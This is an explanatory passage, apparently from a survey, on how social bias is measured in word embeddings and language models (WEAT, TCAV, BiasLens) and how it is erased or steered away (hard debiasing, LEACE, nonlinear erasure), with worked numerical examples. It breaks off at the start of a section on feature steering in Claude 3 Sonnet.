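Suppose the two words in X have associations of 0.30 and 0.20, and the two in Y have −0.10 and 0. The averages are 0.25 and −0.05, a difference of 0.30. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* specifies the sample standard deviation, which is 0.183 for these four numbers. The effect size is therefore 0.30/0.183, or 1.64, close to the maximum of 1.73 for four words.

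A permutation test then checks whether the result could easily be due to chance. It divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds the original one. Four words allow six divisions, and none gives a larger difference than the original here. But by chance alone, the original division would have a one in six probability of giving the largest difference, so p = 0.17. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, and an equally clear separation would be highly significant. A large effect size therefore doesn't guarantee significance, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out.

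Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a word embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size d = 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Men's names were more strongly associated with career words, and women's names with family words (1.81). These effect sizes aren't comparable with those from human studies, because they describe variation among words, not people. In a related test, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations.

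The effect size also doesn't depend on how large the associations are. If the four associations in the example were a hundredth as large, d would still be 1.64. A high score can therefore come from differences too small to matter. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) explains that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists, but that a low score doesn't prove there is none.

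### How one total hides different patterns

A WEAT score compares two target sets, so it doesn't show how either set relates to the attributes on its own. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) therefore also reports an effect size for each target set and the average cosines used to calculate it. The table shows some of its GloVe results. Positive numbers in the last two columns mean that a set is closer to the first attribute, and asterisks mark significant results.

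| Target sets | Attributes | Total | First set alone | Second set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Men's / women's names | career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 |
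| Maths / arts words | male / female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |

Although all the totals are large, only instruments and weapons are clearly associated with opposite poles. Young and old people's names are both closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but old people's names less so. In the other three rows, the two sets lean toward opposite poles, but only the link between women's names and family words is significant.

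In the African American names test shown here, the average cosines with pleasant and unpleasant words were both close to zero. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to a lack of text containing the names. If so, developers would help more by adding representative text than by deleting hostile text.

The total can also mislead in studies of change over time. In embeddings trained on books from each decade, the total for the link between gender and maths or arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. Neither maths (0.38) nor arts (−0.18) had a significant association with gender by itself in that later decade, so the rise may not mean that an old stereotype returned.

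### Sentences and images

A language model's vector for a word depends on the surrounding text, so later versions of the test place each word in a neutral sentence such as "This is a flower". *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used 92 association tests of this general kind, 21 of them about combinations of identities, such as race and gender.

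Cosines between whole activations can be nearly useless in some models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Wolfe and colleagues found average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between every pair of sets, and the flower–insect effect was no longer significant. This can happen when all activations share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. A small effect in such a model is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the association. This problem affects semantic axes less because they are computed from differences between activations, which cancel the shared component.

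CLIP models put images and text in the same space, so researchers can compare images directly with words. Wolfe and colleagues compared images of White and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words. With the words alone, the test showed a bias in favour of White people (d = 1.05). When they put each word into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", it showed a bias in favour of Black people (d = −1.20). In both versions, images of both groups were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. The change in wording shifted the cosine similarities by only about 0.01, but this reversed the direction of a large measured bias.

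The measured bias also depends on the model. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) projected 301 artworks onto an axis from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged" in three models of this type. Google's SigLIP classified 59.4% of them as politically engaged, while OpenCLIP, trained on an open dataset, classified only 4% that way. African masks had the highest scores in SigLIP, but OpenAI's CLIP classified them as apolitical.

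The percentages depend on treating zero as the border between political and apolitical, but zero has no special meaning on such an axis. A brightness axis had a similar problem, with OpenAI's CLIP placing 97.7% of the artworks on the bright side and SigLIP 77.2%. OpenAI's model also ranked neon works photographed against a black background among the brightest, probably because it associates "neon" with "light". The rankings are better evidence of a difference between the models than the percentages, but the brightness test shows that even a ranking can reflect associations between words more than what is in the picture.

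### How sensitive is an output to a concept?

WEAT measures the relation between concepts without using any of the model's decisions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which also uses the model's output. They train a linear probe to separate activations for examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from activations for random examples. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction v, called the concept activation vector.

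The next step is to calculate how much a tiny shift along v would change the model's score h for an answer:

S(x) = ∇h(x)·v

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how strongly the score responds to each number in the activation x. It plays the same role as the weights w in the decision margin formula, but it can differ between inputs. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which S(x) is positive. If moving the activation toward "striped" raises the "zebra" score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

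Any set of examples yields a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random examples. They accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A model that responds very weakly in 90 pictures scores higher than one that responds strongly in 60. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) adds a second score for magnitude, for use with classifiers of abusive language. Both scores describe tiny shifts, so they don't show whether a realistic shift would move a case across the decision threshold.

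Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell, in *Interpreting Social Respect*, were the first to apply TCAV to language. They compared two versions of a model that rates how toxic online comments are. The later version had been trained to reduce bias. They represented abusive and respectful language about LGBT people with toxic and neutral comments from the web, along with identity terms and positive statements that people had contributed to a project for this purpose.

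In the first version of the model, moving a comment toward either the toxic or the neutral examples tended to raise its toxicity rating, so the model had apparently linked the mere mention of these identities to toxicity. In the later version, the scores for toxic and neutral examples were very different, and those for the contributed statements were much lower than before. The paper is a short demonstration and doesn't compare the scores with the errors the two models made, but it shows how the method can detect a change a developer intended.

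### Comparing concepts without a test set

To test behaviour, researchers usually have to write or label hundreds of examples for every bias. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, tried to avoid this with BiasLens, a method that compares concept directions inside a language model. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes sentences about a concept, such as "doctor", and a probe at each layer learns to separate them from random text.
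2. The method steers the model along the probe's direction at every layer while the model processes a short prompt. It increases the steering until the probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. A sparse autoencoder splits the final activations with and without steering into features. The difference between the two sets of features, after scaling, represents the concept.
4. The bias score is the absolute difference between two cosines, for example |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|.

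If "doctor" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "male" and 0.18 with "female", the score is 0.12. Swapping the two similarities gives the same score, so it measures the size of an association but not its direction. The score is also positive when the similarities differ only by chance, so a baseline from random concepts is important.

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with four measures of behaviour on film and business reviews. Each measured how a model's judgement of positive and negative reviews depended on topics such as food or service. The table gives the rank correlations.

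| Model | Gap in F1 score | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The paper's abstract reports correlations above 0.85, but only four of these twelve are that high. Each covers just six topics, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Five of the twelve do, and one of those is negative. The paper is also inconsistent about equal opportunity, for which its text gives 0.43 and 0.60 for the two Gemma models.

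Part of the disagreement arises because the behavioural measures conflict with each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in F1 score and individual fairness had a correlation of −0.83, so a geometric score that agreed perfectly with one would have to disagree with the other. Whether geometry predicts behaviour therefore depends on which behaviour one counts as biased.

BiasLens can still help researchers choose which biases to test. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest BiasLens score for surgery came from the contrast between public and private insurance (0.11). To find out whether this affects patients, researchers would have to give the model the same medical case, changing only the insurance, and compare its recommendations.

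### Does biased geometry lead to biased decisions?

The first large test of this question used word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made English and Spanish embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving the vectors afterward. They then trained systems on each embedding to detect hate speech and to resolve coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to.

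The coreference test compares sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that don't. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician. A biased system does worse when "he" becomes "she". Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores correlated moderately highly with bias in the task in a few conditions, but in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

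Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had been applied to different biases. For example, one of the WEAT word lists concerned maths and arts, while the coreference sentences concerned occupations. When they repeated the experiment with words taken from each task's data, the correlations were now moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, a performance gap of about 0.1 in F1 score could remain.

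The dataset used to measure bias inside a model can also affect whether the measurement predicts the model's decisions. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with gender bias in a task when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). The earlier correlation may have come partly from the shared data, or the second dataset may have contained a different bias.

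Training a model for a task can also weaken the relation between the biases measured beforehand and the model's decisions. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced bias in pretrained language models before fine-tuning them as classifiers. This did little to reduce discrimination by the classifiers. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained that discrimination better than biases in the pretrained models did.

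A more basic explanation is the geometry of the decision margin. In the example of the two towns, the group direction was (1, 0) and the good–bad direction was (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them was 0.6. Suppose a model uses different weights to make decisions in two tasks.

| Weights of the task | Cosine with good–bad | Cosine with group |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.8 | 0.96 |

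Both tasks depend equally on how good someone seems, but moving a person from one town to the other has no effect in the first task and a large effect in the second. The cosine between "group" and "good" is the same in both tasks, so it can't predict this difference. A better predictor is the cosine between the group direction and the decision's weights, which is close to what TCAV measures.

Noise lowers the correlation further. If half of the variance in each measure is noise, even perfectly correlated biases will show a measured correlation of only 0.5. Short word lists and small test sets make this much noise likely. A weak correlation in one study therefore does not rule out a real connection, but measures this noisy are of little use for predicting what a particular model will do.

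### Models that pass direct tests

Bias is harder to measure in modern chat models because they are trained to avoid openly biased answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. On questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two people didn't work hard enough, the model correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

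They then used two indirect tests on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In the word association test, the model gets a list of words and writes one of two names or group labels after each. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the rest, the bias score is

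5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A complete split along stereotypical lines scores 1, and an even split scores 0. In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles, such as leading a workshop on weddings and leading one on management.

Each test found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned eight positive words to "white" and eight negative words to "black". But these words also name colours, and "black" has negative uses unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when the test used names of African origin, so part of the strongest result may come from these other meanings.

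Bai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68, so a probability of 50% would become 73%. They had no access to GPT-4's activations, so they calculated WEAT scores with two OpenAI embedding models. These scores correlated with GPT-4's word associations at 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype, as we would expect if averaging removed noise. The embedding scores predicted decisions less well than the word associations did.

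In Llama 3 8B, whose activations are accessible, geometric bias and word associations agreed on average but not for individual prompts. Word associations again predicted decisions better than geometric bias did. The correlation between the two measures was highest in the middle layers.

The connection between associations and decisions may be weaker in ordinary use. GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its list of associations could have influenced the decision that followed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also closely resembled the associations. The bias was smaller when they asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

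A model's stereotyped associations do not always predict its hiring decisions. Bai and colleagues report similar stereotypes in GPT-4o, yet in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, GPT-4o invited Black candidates and women to interviews more often than White candidates and men with the same résumés. An auditor who used only the association test could therefore have predicted the wrong direction of bias. Choosing which of two people should be a secretary is a different task from deciding whether to interview one person, and later training may have affected the two tasks differently.

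### Are survey answers stable enough?

Researchers also measure a model's values by giving it survey questions written for people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with the format of the question. Agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict agreement on others, and prompting a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A researcher could make the same model look close to a culture or far from it by choosing the format and the questions.

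Researchers can reduce random variation between prompts by averaging over many versions of a question. If the answers to single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 independent prompts has a standard deviation of only 0.05. Bai and colleagues used about 33,600 prompts for this reason. But averaging doesn't remove consistent differences between types of question. If yes-or-no questions consistently give less biased answers than forced choices, as they did for GPT-4, asking more questions of one type only gives a more precise estimate of the bias for that type.

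A better design can cancel some systematic effects, as Christian and colleagues did by prompting reward models with questions about both the best and the worst thing.

The instability may also come from the model rather than the survey. A persona can change both a model's answers and the angles between its concept directions, so there may be no single set of values to measure. In that case, it would be useful to report the range of answers across the contexts in which people will use the model. Measuring activations instead of answers doesn't avoid the problem, since adding one phrase reversed the racial result in CLIP.

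### What a sound measurement needs

A direction should first work on data from a different source than the examples used to find it. Schröder and colleagues found that probes could detect some groups well in one dataset and much worse in another. For Llama models, linear probes had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 1.00 on biographies labelled by their pronouns, but only 0.22 on a dataset of hate speech. This measure depends partly on how common each group is, and some of the labels were unreliable, but a perfect score on biographies still isn't enough to trust a probe elsewhere. The new data should also include the system prompts used in deployment, because probes can misclassify contested statements when the model adopts a persona.

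Control concepts help show what a direction measures. Random concepts give the range of scores to expect by chance. Related concepts can rule out a specific alternative explanation. For example, testing other colour words could show whether a result for "black" and "white" holds for colour words in general. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) used both kinds in a TCAV study of toxicity classifiers. It tested two control concepts alongside five levels of sentiment, and used random concepts as the baseline.

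The remaining requirement is a causal test, in which researchers shift activations along the direction by about as much as real inputs shift them, then count how many decisions change. They should compare the result with shifts of the same length in random directions. Nguyen and Tan found that removing a random subspace reproduced most of the improvement they got from removing their race subspace. Without that comparison, they would have credited the improvement to the race subspace. If developers correct the bias and then train the model further, they need to repeat the test, because the bias can return.

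A study also needs enough cases, and how many depends on its design. Suppose a bias raises a group's acceptance rate from 50% to 54%. With different applicants in each group, a study would need about 2,400 per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. If the study instead presents each application twice, changing only the name, and the model's answers don't otherwise vary between runs, about 200 applications are enough. The bias should then reverse about eight decisions, all in the same direction, and six such reversals would be statistically significant.

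## Can a biased concept be erased from the space?

If a bias lies along a direction, the obvious correction is to remove that direction. Concept erasure transforms vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a concept, such as gender, from them. Since 2016, each new kind of erasure method has fixed a fault in an earlier one, and the latest methods remove nearly everything that standard tests detect in stored vectors. But if the concept is correlated with information required for a task, complete erasure by any method makes the task harder.

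### Removing the gender direction from word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) searched a word2vec embedding, trained on Google News, for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". At least five of ten raters judged 29 of the top 150 pairs to be stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

Hard debiasing first finds a gender direction g by taking the differences between the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "woman" and "man", and computing the main direction these differences share. It then removes the component along g from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition, and rescales the vector to length one.

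It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g, which makes "babysit" equally close to both. This removes some useful distinctions too. For example, English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

Gender information remains in the vectors even though every neutral word now has zero bias as measured by its projection on the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much remains in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on Zhao and colleagues' version of the GloVe embedding, which concentrates gender in one number of each vector so that users can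 drop that number.

| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender bias | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of a word's original bias with that of its neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

So much of the bias remains because removing one direction barely changes the distances between neutral words. The 327 occupation words that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested had an average absolute projection of 0.08 on the gender direction. For two occupations with this projection, removing the direction changes their dot product by only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier that learns to penalize some of these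 words could still penalize the others.

Some of this remaining structure is legitimate. The most biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, which would probably form separate clusters by topic alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep associations among words about fashion or football. The clusters therefore don't show how much of the remaining structure is stereotype rather than subject matter, although a classifier could use either to infer gender.

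### Removing one classifier after another

Instead of choosing a direction in advance, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used trained classifiers to find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Remove the component along the classifier's weights from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than chance.

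Training one classifier and removing the direction it uses is rarely enough to erase a concept. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (2, 1), and the first classifier uses only the first coordinate because the second is noisy. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves a difference of (0, 1), which the next classifier can use.

Repeating the projection damages other information. When other researchers used the method to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 20 rounds removed 360 of its 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still detect the parts of speech. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.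 In the example, removing the direction (2, 1) removes the difference between the groups in both numbers at once.

### When a linear classifier can only guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that when all groups have the same average vector, and only then, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including those developers normally use to train linear classifiers.

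The proof for two groups starts with a linear classifier, which gives each vector x a score b + w·x. When the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). That average score is b + w·(the group's average vector). If both groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so a classifier that ignored x and always gave that score would do at least as well.

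Conversely, suppose the averages differ by δ. At the best constant guess, the gradient of the logarithmic loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of the first group. Since δ is not zero, moving w slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

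r(x) = x − [a·(x − μ) / (a·δ)] δ, with a = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Every vector moves along δ, and a determines how far.

For example, let δ be (2, 1) and μ be (0, 0), with two groups of equal size. Suppose the two numbers in each vector have variances of 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated overall. Then a is (0.5, 1) and a·δ is 2. The group averages, (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), both move to (0, 0), and the vector (3, 0.5) moves to (1, −0.5). The average squared change is 2.5, compared with 3.4 if we ablate the direction of δ instead.

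If activations have an average of zero and the same variance in every direction, a is parallel to δ and LEACE becomes ordinary ablation. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves this and a similar result for the double ablation that Cho and colleagues used to reverse the moral direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so ablation usually changes them more than necessary.

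Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies. BERT encoded each one as a single vector, and a linear classifier predicted the person's profession from it. To measure bias, the researchers took the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in each profession, then combined the gaps over all professions.

| | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
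|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier undid about two thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for women and men overall but not within each profession.

### Equal averages are not enough

Suppose group A takes the values −1 and +1 equally often, and group B always takes 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the absolute value separates them perfectly. Even a linear rule can do better than guessing. If the groups are equally large, answering "A" whenever the value exceeds 0.5 is right for all of B and half of A, or 75% of cases. The theorem still holds because it covers only convex losses, and the number of errors isn't one. A logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would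 give every value a 50% chance of being in A.

Matching the variances doesn't solve the problem either. If B is 0 half of the time, √2 a quarter of the time and −√2 a quarter of the time, both groups have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. But the absolute value still distinguishes the groups, because it is 1 for everyone in A and either 0 or about 1.41 for everyone in B.

Neural networks can use such patterns. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to middle-layer vectors from 13 language models given biographies as input. A small neural network could still identify a person's gender 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender.

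### Nonlinear erasure

*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) was an early attempt at nonlinear erasure. Its method trains a neural network to detect the concept, moves each vector toward the network's decision boundary, where the network can't distinguish the groups, and then repeats this with a new network. Avitan and colleagues found that the method left detection accuracy about 9 points above chance, averaged over their 13 models and three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy).

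Their own method adds a constraint. In each round, it takes the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest and keeps only the part along which nearby, unedited vectors vary. It then moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. This keeps the vector near the curved region of natural activations, which should limit damage to other information. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. The table shows its average results for gender.

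| Erasure method | Gender accuracy | Change in profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 74.3% | +0.2 points |
| LEACE, then removing two directions of unequal variance | 68.7% | −1.6 points |
| MANCE++ | 53.9% | −1.4 points |

A similar procedure without the constraint on direction left detection accuracy 6 to 10 points above chance across the three concepts. It also used the same step setting for every vector, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

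A score of 53.9% doesn't prove that gender is gone. The network that tested for it was smaller than the one used to erase it and trained for fewer steps. In Gemma 3 12B, it detected no gender after LEACE (53.9%) but some after the two further directions were removed (60.6%). Removing directions can't add information, so the network must have missed gender information that remained after LEACE. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best round for each model by its results on the test data, which makes the erasure look somewhat better than it would on new data.

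In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) instead trained two networks. An encoder turns the vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for any statistical dependence between z and the concept. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can leave gender out of z without making the reconstruction worse.

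They proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, z keeps all the other information in x. In practice, training only approximates these conditions. The table compares the results on biographies with those of Obliviator, the leading earlier nonlinear method, at about the same gender accuracy.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
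|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

For Llama, profession accuracy is highest where the most gender information remains. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, but profession is not independent of gender.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that any erasure method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vector, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect.

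### The cost when the concept and the task are correlated

Suppose 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses, and the rest are engineers. The original vectors identify everyone's occupation correctly.

If an eraser removes gender completely, any prediction made from the erased vectors must be "nurse" equally often for women and men, because otherwise the prediction would reveal something about gender. If the prediction is "nurse" for 50 of the 100 people in each group, it is wrong for at least 30 of the 80 female nurses and 30 of the 80 male engineers, so accuracy is at most 70%. No other shared rate gives a higher limit. When the two groups are the same size, the minimum error rate is half the difference between the percentages of women and men who are nurses. Here the difference is 60 percentage points, so the minimum error rate is 30%.

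Linear erasure requires only equal averages, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it faces a similar conflict. If gender and occupation are correlated, and a linear score still separates the occupations on average after erasure, the score must differ by gender within at least one occupation.

Suppose a score is 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, and women average 0.8 while men average 0.2. An eraser could equalise the averages by subtracting 0.6 from every woman's score.

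| Person | Number of people | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Female engineer | 20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Male engineer | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Women and men now both average 0.2, but female nurses score lower than male nurses. Once we know someone's occupation, we can now infer their gender with certainty from the score, whereas before the correction the score added no information about gender. The difference between female nurses and male engineers, the two largest groups, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If the scores contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction lowers the probability that a random nurse scores higher than a random engineer from 92% to 79%.

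The same thing happened with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. The lung was collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure might have looked successful because a classifier for the tube did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone.

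He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that removes only the differences within each diagnosis or occupation. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in detecting collapsed lungs, without revealing much more about the tube within each diagnosis. In the example of the nurses, it would leave the original scores unchanged. Anyone could still guess gender from occupation with 80% accuracy, so this version is suitable only if that inference is acceptable.

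The nonlinear methods show the same trade-off. When Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes from pictures of faces, they also measured the loss on five other attributes. MANCE++ kept the average loss within one point for 39 of the 40 when the other five were nearly unrelated to the erased attribute, but for only 19 when they were the five most closely related, as "wearing lipstick" is to "male". In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, accuracy at predicting the erased concept always stayed near chance, but information correlated with that concept gradually disappeared as the correlation increased.

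This trade-off is a reason to be cautious about the best results on biographies. If a classifier can still identify most nurses and surgeons from the erased vectors, its predictions should indicate something about gender, unless its errors happen to make it predict each profession equally often for women and men. A simple check would be to guess gender from the predicted profession alone. If that worked better than chance, the erasure would be incomplete, whatever the neural network's result.

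### Erasing a concept while a language model runs

The results so far are for word vectors, or for single vectors that summarise a text or an image. Researchers edit such a vector and then train a new classifier whose only input is the edited vector. In a running language model, attention can bring the concept back from other tokens, and nonlinear layers can use patterns that a linear eraser leaves behind. The later layers were also trained on unedited activations, so they may work less well on edited ones.

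Belrose and colleagues tried to solve the first of these problems by applying LEACE at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. Because an edit at one layer affects all later ones, they fitted each layer's eraser to activations already changed by the earlier erasers. The table shows how well several models predicted text after losing linear information about parts of speech, measured in bits per byte (lower is better).

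| Model | No change | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed with LEACE | Predicting from token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models clearly relied on this information, and the two Pythia models ended up worse than a program that ignores context. An older linear eraser did more damage, raising LLaMA 7B to 3.24. We can't tell from this experiment how much harm erasing gender would do, because almost every prediction depends on grammar. The affine concept editing that Karvonen and Marks used in hiring is more relevant, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 3.7 points.

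The effect of erasing a concept also depends on the layer. In BERT, erasing parts of speech with LEACE at a single layer had the largest effect at layer 11 of 12, although probes detect them best in earlier layers. Iterative nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed so many dimensions that the damage may have had little to do with grammar.

It isn't yet clear whether the nonlinear methods would work inside a running model. Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE only on stored vectors. Its edited vectors are the right size to go back into the model, but the method has to search for neighbours of every new vector. The encoder that Simai and colleagues trained produces vectors that the language model can't process, so for text generation they instead used the decoder to steer the model away from toxic language.

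Belrose and colleagues suggest erasing the concept during training, so that the model learns to work without it. They caution that the model might then learn to represent the concept in a nonlinear form that a linear eraser can't remove.

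## Can steering or retraining correct a bias without causing another?

Steering and retraining can both reduce a bias, but studies that looked for side effects usually found some. Steering along one concept's direction often changes judgements about other concepts, as we would expect when the directions overlap. Retraining can also change judgements that its reward does not score, sometimes for the better. We know less about how often a correction creates a new bias, because most studies measure only the bias they target and the model's general ability.

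### Steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic tests of whether steering can reduce social bias. The researchers chose 29 sparse autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social groups, politics or neutrality. They steered the model along each feature by factors from −20 to 20.

At steering factors between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on general and medical knowledge stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside that range, it dropped sharply. In one example, the researchers steered the model along a feature for awareness of gender bias while it completed a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At a factor of 5, the model added remarks about nursing being a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead of completing the sentence.

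The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Many give too little information to answer, so choosing a person instead of "can't be determined" can reveal a stereotype. They also asked multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The table shows how some results changed as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | What changed | Change |
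|---|---|---|
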